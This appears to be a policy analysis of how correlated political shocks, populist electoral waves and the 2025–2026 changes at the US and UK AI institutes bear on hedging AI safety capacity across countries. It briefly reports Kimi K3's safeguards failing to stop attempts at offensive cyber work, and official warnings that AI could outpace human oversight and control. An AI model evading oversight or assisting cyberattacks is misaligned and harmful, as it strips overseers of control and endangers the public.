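Tail dependence, the tendency of extreme events to occur together, is hard to estimate even when data are plentiful. In *Estimating the tail-dependence coefficient*, Frahm, Junker and Schmidt (2005) drew 2,000 points from a mixture of normal distributions, which has no tail dependence, and 2,000 from a distribution whose tail dependence is 0.64. The two plots looked similar, as did the estimates from them. They then tested six estimation methods on simulated samples with a correlation of 0.5 and no tail dependence. The average estimates ranged from 0.16 to 0.36 with 250 observations per sample, and still ranged from 0.12 to 0.36 with 5,000. A Student t copula with many degrees of freedom can also be hard to distinguish from a Gaussian one (*Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis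 for Financial Assets Dependences*).

The oldest AI safety institutes are only three years old. Collecting 250 observations at one per four-year political cycle would take a thousand years. Pooling many countries adds fewer independent observations than it appears to, because their records cover the same three years and any shock they shared in that period counts only once.

Political shocks are also hard to count. A stock market's monthly fall is a single number, but an institute may have its mandate changed in February, lose its director in the summer and have its budget cut the next year. Whether that is one shock or three is a matter of judgement, as is how close in time two shocks must be to count as simultaneous. Almost any two policy changes coincide over a four-year window, but almost none do over one month. Abolition is also the most severe shock possible, so there is no sequence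 of ever more extreme shocks along which to take a limit.

The comparison with stock markets may overstate the danger for institutions. A frightened investor can sell in five countries on the same day, which ties the markets together. Safety institutes have no shared investors, and employment contracts, annual budgets and statutes slow down any government that wants to close one. But one government can influence another directly, and a decision to retreat from AI safety can last for years, while share prices often recover. Stock markets are also more closely linked in losses than in gains, which may not be true of institutes. Britain and the United States announced theirs in the same month, so good news has clustered at least once.

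Longin and Solnik's result supports the claim that countries that look only moderately correlated on average can be much more correlated in a crisis. It cannot give a value of r or λ for AI policy.

### Listing the shocks instead

Without good estimates, analysts have to reason from causes. They can list the events that could hit several countries at once and assess how badly each event would hurt the safety body in each host country. Under the common-shock model, the event to look for is one that would remove every safety body.

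| Possible common shock | What makes a country exposed |
|---|---|
| Washington presses allies to stop testing or regulating American models | Dependence on the United States for trade or defence |
| Leading developers withdraw access to their models | Testing that rests on voluntary agreements |
| Voters in many countries turn to parties hostile to regulators or experts | An election soon, and a body that a minister can close alone |
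| Governments compete to attract AI investment | A domestic AI company, or hopes of one |
| A recession forces spending cuts | A small body with a yearly budget and few defenders |

A country can be exposed to some of these shocks and safe from others, so how well two countries with the same overall risk work as partners depends on whether they are exposed to the same ones. A British and a Japanese institute that both test American models by agreement would both be hit by the second shock, whatever happens in their elections. A body with a legal right to demand access would be less exposed to the second shock but more likely to attract the first. A country whose safety work grows after a shock, as Franklin hopes some will, is an even better partner than one the shock doesn't affect.

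The chance of losing every safety body can never exceed the risk facing the safest one, however the risks depend on one another. This follows from the upper Fréchet–Hoeffding bound, covered in Haugh's notes, which limits how likely several events are to happen together. If four hosts each have a 20% risk and a fifth has 5%, the chance of total loss is at most 5%, even if every shock that reaches the fifth country also reaches the others. That is half the floor in the common-shock model. This is a strong case for putting at least one body where political risk is lowest, or for insulating an existing one, even if that means having fewer hosts.

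The guarantee is only as reliable as the 5% figure, which is a judgement about institutions that have existed for three years at most. A list of shocks has a similar weakness, because it contains only the events that somebody thought of, but it can still be used to compare options. Adding a sixth country that shares none of the listed shocks with the first five is worth more than adding several that share them all, whether the probability of the worst shock is 5% or 15%.

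## Whether populist electoral waves move together across democracies

If voters in many countries turn towards parties hostile to regulators and experts, several AI safety institutions could be affected at once. How much this threatens the hedge of spreading them across countries depends on whether populists tend to win in different countries at about the same time, and on whether their governments treat AI safety worse than others do.

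Political scientists usually call a leader or party populist if they present politics as a struggle between the true people and a corrupt elite. The definition covers both left and right, though most recent research concerns right-wing parties that campaign against immigration. Elections in different countries could move together because the countries face the same problems, because parties copy one another, or because voters react to what they see abroad. Shared problems tend to push countries in the same direction, but reactions to events abroad can push them in opposite directions.

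### Shared causes

The best evidence on shared causes concerns financial crises. *The political aftermath of financial crises* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) combines data on more than 800 elections in 20 advanced democracies between 1870 and 2014 with records of more than 100 crises. In the five years after a systemic banking crisis, the far-right vote rose by about a third on average, so a party on 9% would reach about 12%. The far left did not gain to the same degree. Government majorities shrank and parliaments split into more parties. Neither ordinary recessions nor severe falls in output without a banking crisis had a comparable effect. The economists suspect that voters blame financial crises on policy failure and favouritism, and resent the bailouts. Most of the effects had disappeared ten years after the crisis.

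Some financial crises cross many borders, as in the 1930s and 2008, and others stay regional, like the Scandinavian banking crises of the early 1990s. A Nordic host and a Canadian host would not have shared that regional shock, as two Nordic hosts would have.

In *Populists in Power* (2024), the same economists classified about 1,500 leaders of 60 countries since 1900 and found 51 populists. The share of countries with a populist leader peaked in the 1930s, fell to a low in the 1980s and reached its record in 2018, at 16 of the 60. The rise to that record took almost 30 years, so although it looks like a wave, it was too slow to count as a sudden shock.

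Even in 2018, only 16 of the 60 countries had populist leaders. If those 16 had been distributed at random, the chance that five given host countries all had one would have been about 0.1%. But their distribution was not random, because populism tends to return to the same countries. Only 27 of the 60 had ever had a populist government, and having had one strongly predicts having another. Those 27 include four members of the AI safety network (Britain, the United States, Japan and South Korea) but not France, Canada or Australia.

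Inflation and migration are also among the pressures that Western governments share, according to a Harvard Kennedy School interview on Britain's 2024 election. But these pressures hurt whichever party is in office, so whether populists benefit depends on who is governing.

### Copying between parties

Parties copy one another across borders, though the pattern is more complicated than contagion. *Contagion From Abroad* (Van de Wardt, Pilet and colleagues, 2023) records 2,191 new parties in 17 Western European countries between 1961 and 2016 and sorts them into 74 families, such as greens, pirate parties and the populist radical right. It estimates whether a new party from a family was more likely to appear in one country after others from that family had appeared abroad, using foreign elections held about five years earlier on average.

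New parties abroad encouraged new ones at home however badly they had done, while established parties abroad encouraged them by winning votes, up to a point. Going from the lowest to the highest observed level of foreign entry added about a quarter of a new party. To check whether similar countries were simply responding to similar conditions, the researchers merged the 74 families into broader groups. The effect disappeared, which suggests that founders look to parties very like their own. But these results concern parties entering elections, which is far from forming a government, and the five-year delay is longer than most parliamentary terms.

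*Backlash policy diffusion to populists in power* (Adams, Böhmelt and colleagues, 2022) is the main study of parties that already exist. It covers 264 parties in 26 European democracies from 1977 to 2017. It places each party's manifesto on a scale from 1 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right) and estimates how that position depended on the earlier positions of parties governing abroad. The estimates control for the party's own previous position, its domestic rivals, the median voter, economic globalisation, and fixed differences between parties and between years.

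| Parties governing abroad | Coefficient | Average number | Response to a one-unit shift by all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Populist | −0.013 | 2.55 | 0.033 units in the opposite direction |
| Not populist | +0.003 | 23.93 | 0.079 units in the same direction |

Parties moved away from populist governments and towards non-populist ones. Each populist government had a stronger effect than each non-populist one, but there were far fewer populist governments, so their total effect was smaller. Over the long run, parties shifted 0.10 to 0.15 units away from populist governments, and governing parties shifted about 0.40 units towards non-populist ones.

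Adams and colleagues think parties abroad distance themselves from governing populists because populists visibly struggle in office. A populist party promises to fight the elite, but to govern it needs coalition partners, civil servants and experts. If it cooperates with them, its supporters feel betrayed, and if it refuses, it achieves little. The exception is other populist parties, which copied populist governments abroad.

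These effects are small on a nine-unit scale, and the data have weaknesses. Parties publish manifestos only at elections, so the researchers assumed that positions stayed the same in between. The 4,049 yearly observations therefore contain much less independent information than 4,049 separate measurements would. The researchers also used a 2017–2018 survey to decide which parties had been populist since 1977, although a second dataset that lets the label change over time gave similar results.

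The positive figure for non-populist governments may matter more for safety institutes. If AI policy spreads the way left–right positions do, which the study did not test, other governments would be more likely to follow a mainstream government that dropped AI safety than a populist one that did so.

### Voters who react to results abroad

Foreign elections also affect voters directly and tend to polarise them. Böhmelt, Ezrow and Zur (2024), in *Anti-immigration party success abroad and voter polarization at home*, used surveys from 27 European democracies between 2002 and 2016. They measured polarisation as the spread of answers on whether to admit immigrants from poorer countries outside Europe. When anti-immigration parties won more votes abroad, the spread at home grew the next year. The immediate effect was very small. A rise of a tenth in the average foreign vote, say from 10% to 11%,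 increased the spread by 0.006 on a four-point question. The effect could build up over time, since polarised countries tend to stay polarised.

Their other test used a panel of Austrian voters interviewed before and after the German election of September 2017, in which the anti-immigration AfD won 12.6% and entered parliament for the first time. The researchers measured the squared distance between each person's view and the average view on whether immigrants pay more into social security than they take out. This rose by about 5% after the German vote. It rose by much more among people interviewed closest to the election, but that sample was small and the estimates were imprecise. The change seemed to come mainly from left-leaning Austrians becoming more favourable to immigrants. The researchers accept that they cannot rule out other causes. An obvious one is Austria's own election, which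 took place two days after the second round of interviews ended.

Polarisation makes extreme results more likely in a country but does not make them match results abroad. After a populist win in one country, voters on both sides in a neighbouring country may be angrier, and the direction of its next election then depends on which side is larger.

Donald Trump's return to office in 2025 is a larger test. In *Trump has no effect on far-right support in Europe*, Carbonell and Schaumann (2025) compared voting intentions across Europe before the American election with those in April 2025. Average support for parties to the right of the mainstream conservatives had barely changed. Support rose slightly in some countries, including Germany and Spain, and fell slightly in the Netherlands and Hungary. Carbonell and Schaumann argue that Trump made far-right ideas more respectable but also made his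 European allies look unpatriotic, and that the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Voters can also turn against a foreign populist while staying loyal to their own. Among supporters of Reform UK, Britain's populist right party, disapproval of Trump rose from 28% to 53% in two weeks after his public clash with Ukraine's president in February 2025. Reform's own support still grew, from 14.3% of the vote in 2024 to above 25% in polls by the following spring, according to NZIIA's *A ‘Trump slump’ has lifted the left in Canada and now Australia*.

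Balfour, Lehne and Ventura (2025) likewise conclude in *The European Radical Right in the Age of Trump 2.0* that domestic politics mostly drives European results. Members of the Trump administration endorsed candidates in Germany, Romania and Poland, but there is little evidence that this changed any votes. The paper also cites a calculation by the Economist that is useful for a hedge. Since 2020, radical-right parties in Europe have won 24% of votes in legislative elections and 23% of seats, but only 14% of the seats held by governing parties. Mainstream parties prefer to form coalitions with one another, so when radical-right parties gain votes, their share of government rises by less.

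### Canada and Australia in 2025

Canada is the clearest case of a country moving the opposite way from the United States. In January 2025 the Conservatives led the governing Liberals by about 25 points. Trump then imposed tariffs and talked of making Canada the 51st state, and by 19 March the Liberals had overtaken the Conservatives, according to Harvard International Review's *A Toxic Brand*. In April the Liberals won with 43.5% of the vote, while the Conservatives received just over 41% (Deseret News, 2025).

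It is uncertain how much of this was due to Trump, because the unpopular prime minister, Justin Trudeau, resigned in the month Trump was inaugurated. Environics Institute (2025) says both events disrupted the campaign the Conservatives wanted. The stronger evidence for a Trump effect comes from the 2025 Canadian Election Study. Allison Harell, a political scientist in Montreal, presented it in CEVIPOL's *Exogenous shocks and identity threats* (2026) and argues that American threats led supporters of smaller parties to vote Liberal on an unprecedented scale. The Conservatives also gained ground, so Canadians were uniting behind the party they trusted to deal with Washington more than they were turning against the right.

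The evidence is weaker for Australia, where Labor won 94 of 150 seats in May 2025. Brookings (2026) attributes both countries' results to anti-Trump feeling. But *The 2025 Australian Federal Election* (Cameron, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) reports that 36% of voters in the Australian Election Study named the cost of living as their most important issue, and that voters preferred Labor's policies in nine of ten areas. The study also found the opposition leader, Peter Dutton, to be the most unpopular candidate for prime minister in its history, according to AAP (2025). The share of Australians who trusted the United States to defend their country did fall, from 73% in 2022 to 54%. Cameron and colleagues treat American tariffs as part of the background to Labor's win, alongside leadership and policy.

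Direct threats seem to be why the Canadian reaction was so strong. Few countries depend on the United States as heavily or share a border with it, and Balfour and colleagues note that the anti-Trump wave some expected in Europe did not arrive. Canada might therefore be a good partner for an American institute in electoral terms, because a hostile government in Washington can help a friendlier one stay in power in Ottawa. But Canada's dependence on the United States would also make it easier for Washington to put pressure on a Canadian institute.

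### The setbacks of 2025 and 2026

After the November 2026 US midterms, AP's *Can Trump's midterm defeat derail Europe's far right?* (2026) counted at least eight national setbacks in about 18 months for nationalist, anti-immigration parties or leaders.

| Country | Populists' position before the vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Romania | Out of government | George Simion narrowly lost the presidential election |
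| Netherlands | Had been in the governing coalition | Geert Wilders's party lost 11 seats |
| Portugal | Out of government | André Ventura lost the presidential election by two to one |
| Hungary | In office for 16 years | Viktor Orbán lost by a landslide |
| Sweden | Supported the government in parliament | The Sweden Democrats lost 11 seats and the left-leaning opposition won narrowly |
| Serbia | In office | Aleksandar Vučić conceded to a student-led movement |
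| Brazil | Out of government | Flávio Bolsonaro narrowly lost to President Lula |
| United States | In office | Republicans lost both houses of Congress |

Over the same period, populists won the presidencies of Poland, Chile and Colombia.

The lists of eight populist setbacks and three populist wins are not comparable, so the larger number of setbacks does not establish a wave against populists. A setback can be a loss in the seat count or a defeated challenger, while all three wins are presidencies. Balfour and colleagues reported that the populist ANO party was on track to win the Czech parliamentary election of October 2025, which is on neither list.

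Some of the setbacks were also fairly mild. Ventura won about a third of the vote for president in Portugal, more than the 22.8% his party, Chega, took in the parliamentary election of May 2025. In Brazil, Bolsonaro finished first in the opening round with about 47%, according to ECPS, and narrowly lost the second.

### Punishing whoever governs

Five of the eight setbacks hit populists who were in office or had been supporting a government. Voters may have been punishing whoever governs, which is a simpler explanation than a turn against populism.

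There is plenty of evidence that electoral waves move together across democracies. Steven Levitsky, a political scientist at Harvard, found that voters removed the incumbents in 40 of 54 elections in Western democracies between 2020 and late 2024 (Fortune, 2024). In 2024, every governing party that faced a national election in a developed country lost vote share, for the first time in almost 120 years of records, according to a Financial Times analysis cited by VOA. Pew Research Center found that economic trouble was a consistent theme. The wave brought the centre-left to power in Britain and Trump to power in the United States.

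On this view, the populists' defeats in 2026 were the second half of the same process. Analysts told AP that American voters may have punished Trump's economic record more than his ideas. Hungary's economy had helped Orbán win earlier elections, but by 2025 it was struggling. Reuters' *Trump's tariffs inflict political pain on Hungary's Orban, other European far-right leaders* (2025) warned that American trade policy could make it worse. One populist government can weaken another politically by damaging its economy.

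The explanation does not cover every case. Populist challengers lost in Romania, Portugal and Brazil, and governing parties survived in Canada, Australia and Brazil. Descamps, Marx and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Incumbency Advantage*, used national elections worldwide since 1945 to estimate how winning one election affects a party's chance of staying in office beyond the end of its term. They found that winning raises that chance, including in established democracies. The heavy incumbent losses since 2020 therefore seem to result from particular conditions, above all inflation, that many countries faced at once.

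When voters in several countries punish incumbents at once, the political direction of the change depends on who was in office. Suppose two countries host AI safety bodies, and the same economic shock replaces both governments with their opponents. If both governments supported AI safety, both bodies lose their political backing. If only one did, the two countries swap positions and one supportive government remains. Hosts whose governments come from opposing camps are therefore better protected against this shock than hosts whose governments agree. This protection fails if any change of government harms the bodies, for instance because new ministers like to reorganise what their predecessors built.

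France will be the next large test, in spring 2027. Marine Le Pen, whose National Rally has never governed the country, leads the field for the presidential election. The defeats in Budapest and Washington should hurt her if foreign populists' troubles put French voters off, but she should benefit if voters simply want to remove whoever is in power. Her party seems to see the danger of being associated with foreign populists and now keeps its distance from Trump. One election cannot settle the matter, and a court ruling may complicate it further. France's highest court plans to rule by early April, a few weeks before the first round, on Le Pen's appeal against an embezzlement conviction.

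### When countries vote

Countries vote at different times, which protects institutions spread across them from short-lived political moods but does little against long ones. If a mood lasts six months, a country that votes every four years has a one in eight chance of holding its election during that period. Two such countries with unrelated calendars have a one in 64 chance of both voting during it. The Canadian reversal took about three months, and most democracies had no national election in that time.

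The political effects of a financial crisis are different because they are strongest for about five years. Every country with terms of five years or less will vote at least once in that time, so staggered elections delay the losses but don't prevent them. The delay can still help, because if one country's institute closes two years before the next comes under threat, other institutes may have time to hire its staff and copy its tests.

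Election timing also depends on the political mood. Governments that can choose the date tend to hold elections when it suits them. Mark Carney, who replaced Trudeau in March 2025, held one the following month, while the Liberals were ahead. Fragile coalitions can collapse at bad moments, as the Dutch one did.

### Does a populist win mean less AI safety?

Correlated elections matter for safety institutes only if populist governments treat them differently from other governments. We might expect this because populists distrust experts and independent officials, who make up these institutes. Balfour and colleagues also find that radical-right parties want a looser EU with less power to make laws that bind its members, which threatens the EU AI Office more than it threatens national institutes.

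But Balfour and colleagues say that on many economic questions, radical-right parties rarely have a distinct programme and mostly support their country's usual position. They have influenced the EU most on migration. The EU has also weakened its climate rules, mainly because of mainstream worries about competitiveness, which the radical right welcomed and encouraged. It could weaken its AI rules for similar reasons.

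The record on AI is short, but both populist and other governments have retreated from safety measures. When France, Germany and Italy opposed EU rules on general-purpose models in late 2023, France had a centrist president, Germany a government led by Social Democrats, and Italy a prime minister from the radical right. In 2025 a populist president revoked American safety requirements, and within weeks a centre-left government in Britain narrowed the mandate of its AI safety institute. Because these are all cases of retreat, they cannot show how often populists leave safety work in place.

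A short calculation shows why this matters. Let ρ be the correlation between populist wins in two countries, p the chance that either has a populist government, and q each country's overall risk of losing its safety capacity. Let a be that risk under a populist government and b the risk under any other. If the type of government is the only link between the two countries, the correlation of their losses is:

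r = ρ × (a − b)² × p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))

The difference is squared because the two losses can be related only if each country's type of government affects its own safety body. The table uses p = 25%, roughly the peak share of populist leaders in 2018, and q = 20%, as in the earlier examples.

| Risk under populists compared with other governments | Correlation of losses if ρ = 0.5 | If ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
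| The same | 0 | 0 |
| Twice as high | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Three times as high | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Ten times as high | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Only populists cause losses | 0.38 | 0.75 |

If populists only triple the risk, elections contribute very little to the correlation, even if populists always win in both countries at once. With these numbers, elections could produce the finance-based estimate of 0.49 for political risk only if nearly all losses come from populists and their wins are strongly correlated.

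The losses can also be negatively correlated, which is a true hedge. This happens when ρ is negative, as between the United States and Canada in 2025. It can also happen when ρ is positive, if populists in one country cut safety work while those in another expand it, perhaps out of distrust of foreign technology companies. The squared term then becomes the product of a positive and a negative number, and a wave that carried both into office would help one institute and harm the other.

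The remaining correlation would have to come from pressures on governments of every kind, such as competition for AI investment and lobbying by the same developers. Carbonell made a similar distinction when he told Euronews (2025) that European voting is very independent of the United States, but technology regulation follows American developments more closely.

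## The 2025 renaming of the US and UK institutes and what became of them

In 2025, governments from opposite sides of politics removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Britain's Labour government renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February, and in June the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). These two institutes had designed and run most government tests of frontier AI, so the value of spreading institutions across countries as a hedge depends heavily on whether one pressure moved both governments or each acted for its own reasons. What the institutes did over the next year and a half is better evidence on that than their new names.

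### Two new names

When the British institute was renamed, it also narrowed its scope, announcing that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Rachovitsa writes in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that "societal impacts" became "societal resilience" in the institute's public wording, and that the phrases "unequal outcomes", "harming individual welfare" and "public accountability" disappeared. The technology secretary at the time also questioned whether the institute's staff should be assessing bias, discrimination or free expression.

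Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US institute. NIST, the standards agency that houses it, had already told partner scientists to drop "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them, and Rachovitsa adds that "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" were also dropped. Carvao (2025) interpreted the new name as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

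Britain took political speech off its institute's list, whereas the United States replaced one set of concerns about it with another. The administration's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study Chinese models and, as appropriate, publish evaluations of how closely they follow the Chinese Communist Party's talking points and censorship. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, quotes the instruction in a letter to Lutnick.

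Both governments also refused to sign the statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit in February 2025, and both suggested that the international network of institutes change its name. Other members rejected the change at the time. Rachovitsa quotes the director of South Korea's institute on the tension this caused: "We are doing science – and safety risks don't suddenly disappear".

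However, the United States did not take part in the network's second and third joint tests, both of which Britain helped lead. The US institute was withdrawing from shared work even in the months when the two institutes looked most alike from outside.

### The American body in 2026

For most of its first year under the new name, CAISI kept testing models and publishing some of the results. It released an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and one of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. Four days later, according to AI Law Wiki's *News CAISI Google Microsoft xAI May 2026* (2026), it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release. Its access to American developers was therefore growing more than a year after President Trump revoked the federal safety requirements.

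In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic (the company that makes the Claude models), as director of the US institute. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still going through the formalities of joining. A Commerce official thanked Burns and cited only a change of direction. Khanna, however, says the administration ousted Burns four days into the job, and that many people blamed its hostility to Anthropic.

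Fall resigned after three months as director. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported the resignation on 20 July, and a Commerce Department official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. Khanna cites press reports that the White House forced Fall out. Arvind Raman, the new head of the institute's parent agency, NIST, also became its acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but in early November there was still none.

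White House control of the body seems to have begun the same April. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Lutnick invited two presidential officials that month to help manage CAISI. They were Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order directing the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. The NSA's director decides when to share those measurements with developers and researchers. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI, and later reports said it had to stop publishing its findings.

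Budd (2026), a Republican senator, objected in a letter dated 26 June and asked for CAISI's research to stay public as far as possible. He addressed it to Cairncross and Kratsios and only copied Lutnick, whose department houses CAISI. That fits The Information's account of who was in charge.

The halt was not total at first. On 23 July the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST published it as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The institutes found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. The British partnership may explain the exception, since one government cannot easily suppress a finding that another already has. The model's Chinese origin may also have helped.

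In an August letter, Khanna complained that CAISI's newest evaluations left out propaganda and censorship, although the president had asked for that work in his own Action Plan. Khanna also asked why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November, according to an Associated Press report that ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

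In the autumn the body received a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), for reasons unrelated to its work. In September, Trump had ordered every federal department and agency to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The State Department applied the rule to emails, speeches, websites and job titles, according to *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). It would therefore be wrong to count this name change as a political shock.

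The important change that autumn was organisational. In October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Defenders think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

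The US institute could use more money. Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2026, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets each year. Hostility in Congress does not seem to be the cause, since in June the House science committee voted unanimously to write the institute into law, with $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought this was too little and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say how much the institute needed. He also proposed lifting a cap on the number of technical experts it could hire, and withdrew that too.

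### The British institute over the same period

The British institute has kept its 2025 name, and its political standing has risen. Labour has governed throughout, although Andy Burnham has replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister.

On 24 October 2026 the UK government promised more money for AI safety. It justified this entirely on security grounds, saying that Britain would get the economic benefits only if it could withstand "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats", as quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *UK Pledges More Funding to Guard Against AI Risks* (2026). The Budget four days later set aside £500 million, on top of £200 million from an earlier spending review, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The new money also covers cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, so the institute will get only part of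 it.

It has also continued to publish, including the joint assessment of Kimi K3 and a *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In October its staff gave public evidence to Parliament, alongside the developers whose models it tests. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the session, which began with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explaining the safety concerns that led them to leave.

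In de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), published at the end of November, the institute's two directors told him that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They stressed their uncertainty but thought that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham read the passage aloud to a committee of MPs and credited the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak with founding the institute, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

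Burnham then gave the institute the additional tasks of publishing details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami, offering developers independent evaluations of their models, and lending its expertise to other countries. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

None of this gives the institute much legal protection. It is a research organisation inside a government department, and ministers could narrow its mandate again as easily as they did in 2025. They have already rearranged the departments around it. The address on a committee chair's letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), shows that by September 2026 the minister for AI attended Cabinet and worked across the Cabinet Office and a combined business and science ministry. The November letter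 became public because the prime minister asked the institute to publish it, and a prime minister who disliked its contents could have kept it private.

The institute also still depends on companies' goodwill, and a hold on its access to models in 2026 exposed this weakness. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs call its work "invaluable" but point out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that it will see models before release, hear about incidents, or get a developer to act when the two disagree about a risk.

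The table compares the two bodies in November 2026.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Third since 2023 | Second since 2023 |
| Mandate | Tests and standards for advanced models, with the White House closely involved | Tests of serious risks, leaving out bias and freedom of speech; new work on international standards |
| Yearly budget | Up to $10 million | About eight times as much |
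| Staff | Very small, after several departures | More than 100 technical staff |
| Leadership | Acting director since July, who also runs NIST | Two directors |
| Publications | Halted | Continuing |
| Independence | Officials report informally to the White House | Inside a ministry, with no legal protection from ministers |

### Retreat or protection

People who follow these institutes disagree about what the word "security" did to them. (Only the British one has it in its name. The American body would get it under the House bill, which would call it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.)

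Rachovitsa argues that the renaming marked a retreat because AI security is narrower than AI safety. AI security means protecting models, systems and infrastructure from outside threats and malicious people, while AI safety covers every kind of risk to systems, individuals and society, whether or not anyone intends harm. An institute that took "security" literally would ignore a model that discriminates against job applicants, or one that escapes its developer's control without an attacker's involvement. Rachovitsa concludes that both institutes now work only on security risks.

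The other view is that renaming the institutes protected their core work. Bias and misinformation were the subjects most likely to provoke politicians who saw them as a cover for censorship, and an institute that dropped them could keep testing whether models help people make weapons or break into computers. Haven's 2024 advice to the international network followed the same reasoning.

The institutes' published work can help us choose between these views. The British institute's early evaluations covered dangerous capabilities and jailbreaks, and before the renaming it also tested models' effects on society and their ability to manipulate people. In late 2024 the two institutes published joint pre-release tests of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model, covering biology, cyberattacks and software development. So although the British government's 2023 promises included bias, it was a fairly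 small part of the tests.

Since the renaming, the British institute has helped run an international exercise on AI agents, assessed Kimi K3's hacking abilities and warned the prime minister about losing control of AI. That warning is hard to reconcile with Rachovitsa's conclusion. A system that improves faster than people can oversee it is a classic safety problem, and it can go wrong without a malicious outsider. In practice, the institute seems to use "security" to cover any sufficiently serious risk.

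On bias and accountability, though, the critics are right, and no other part of government has clearly taken over the work the institute dropped. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) found that ministers had taken important steps on some AI risks, especially national security. It also found that AI was harming people's rights to equality and privacy, with minority groups most exposed, and that no single body coordinated regulation. A research institute with no enforcement powers could not have filled that gap alone, but it could have supplied evidence about how the models behave.

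It is much less clear whether the new name protected the institute's core work. The institute had support from both main parties before the change, and events did more than the name to secure the funding. Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. He speaks freely of "AI safety" 21 months after the government dropped the phrase from the institute's title, so the term cannot have carried much political risk in Britain. If the new name did protect the institute in 2025, it was probably from Washington's displeasure.

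The US record fits neither view well. The renamed body survived an administration that had scrapped the previous one's AI policy, and it signed new testing agreements in 2026, as the protection argument predicts. But it also lost two directors and its freedom to publish that year. A simple retreat from risk doesn't explain these losses, because the same White House was setting up a classified process to measure how dangerous models are, and its plans for testing models before release still include a role for CAISI.

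A better explanation is that security work tends to be secret. Once a government treats model testing as a matter of national security, intelligence agencies can claim a role in it, and they usually do not publish their work. This is a drawback of dropping "safety" to protect an institute, but not an inevitable one. Britain's institute has kept publishing with "security" in its name, and Budd wanted CAISI and the NSA to work side by side.

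The American publications also changed focus before they stopped. The joint tests of 2024 covered American companies' models, while the evaluations from 2025 and 2026 that Budd and Khanna cite all covered Chinese ones. An administration has little reason to suppress bad news about a foreign rival, so those reports are weak evidence that CAISI was independent, even in the year when it was still publishing.

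### One shock or two

The US and UK governments both changed course in 2025, but only mildly. Within a few months, both moved away from bias, fairness and the vocabulary of safety, took the same side in Paris, and made the same proposal to the network. Political changes to an institute can range from a new name to abolition, and Britain went as far as narrowing its institute's mandate. It is doubtful that even this counts as a political shock, because most of the British institute's testing went on as before.

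Most of the changes in 2026 were in the US. The White House gained influence over the US institute in April, the institute was publishing fewer reports by June, its second director left in July, and by November its staff answered informally to the president's office. This loss of independence is a more serious grade of shock, and it had no equivalent in Britain, where the institute gained money and influence in the same months. Whether the two countries' shocks coincide therefore depends on which changes are counted. The institutes' name changes and dropped subjects coincided, but changes in their staffing, leadership, publication and independence did not.

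This split is encouraging for a hedge, especially because it shows that a shared cause need not produce losses in both countries if their governments respond differently. In 2026 the two governments were reacting to some of the same things, including fast-improving models and growing fear of AI-enabled cyberattacks. Washington responded by moving testing closer to the White House and the intelligence agencies, while London gave a public institute more work.

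Burnham's stated reasons for the British expansion, though, were AI's rapid progress, the attacks at home and the coming G20 presidency, not the weakening of the American body. The expansion was therefore not a hedge in the strict sense, and without those events Britain might well have done nothing to make up for the American loss.

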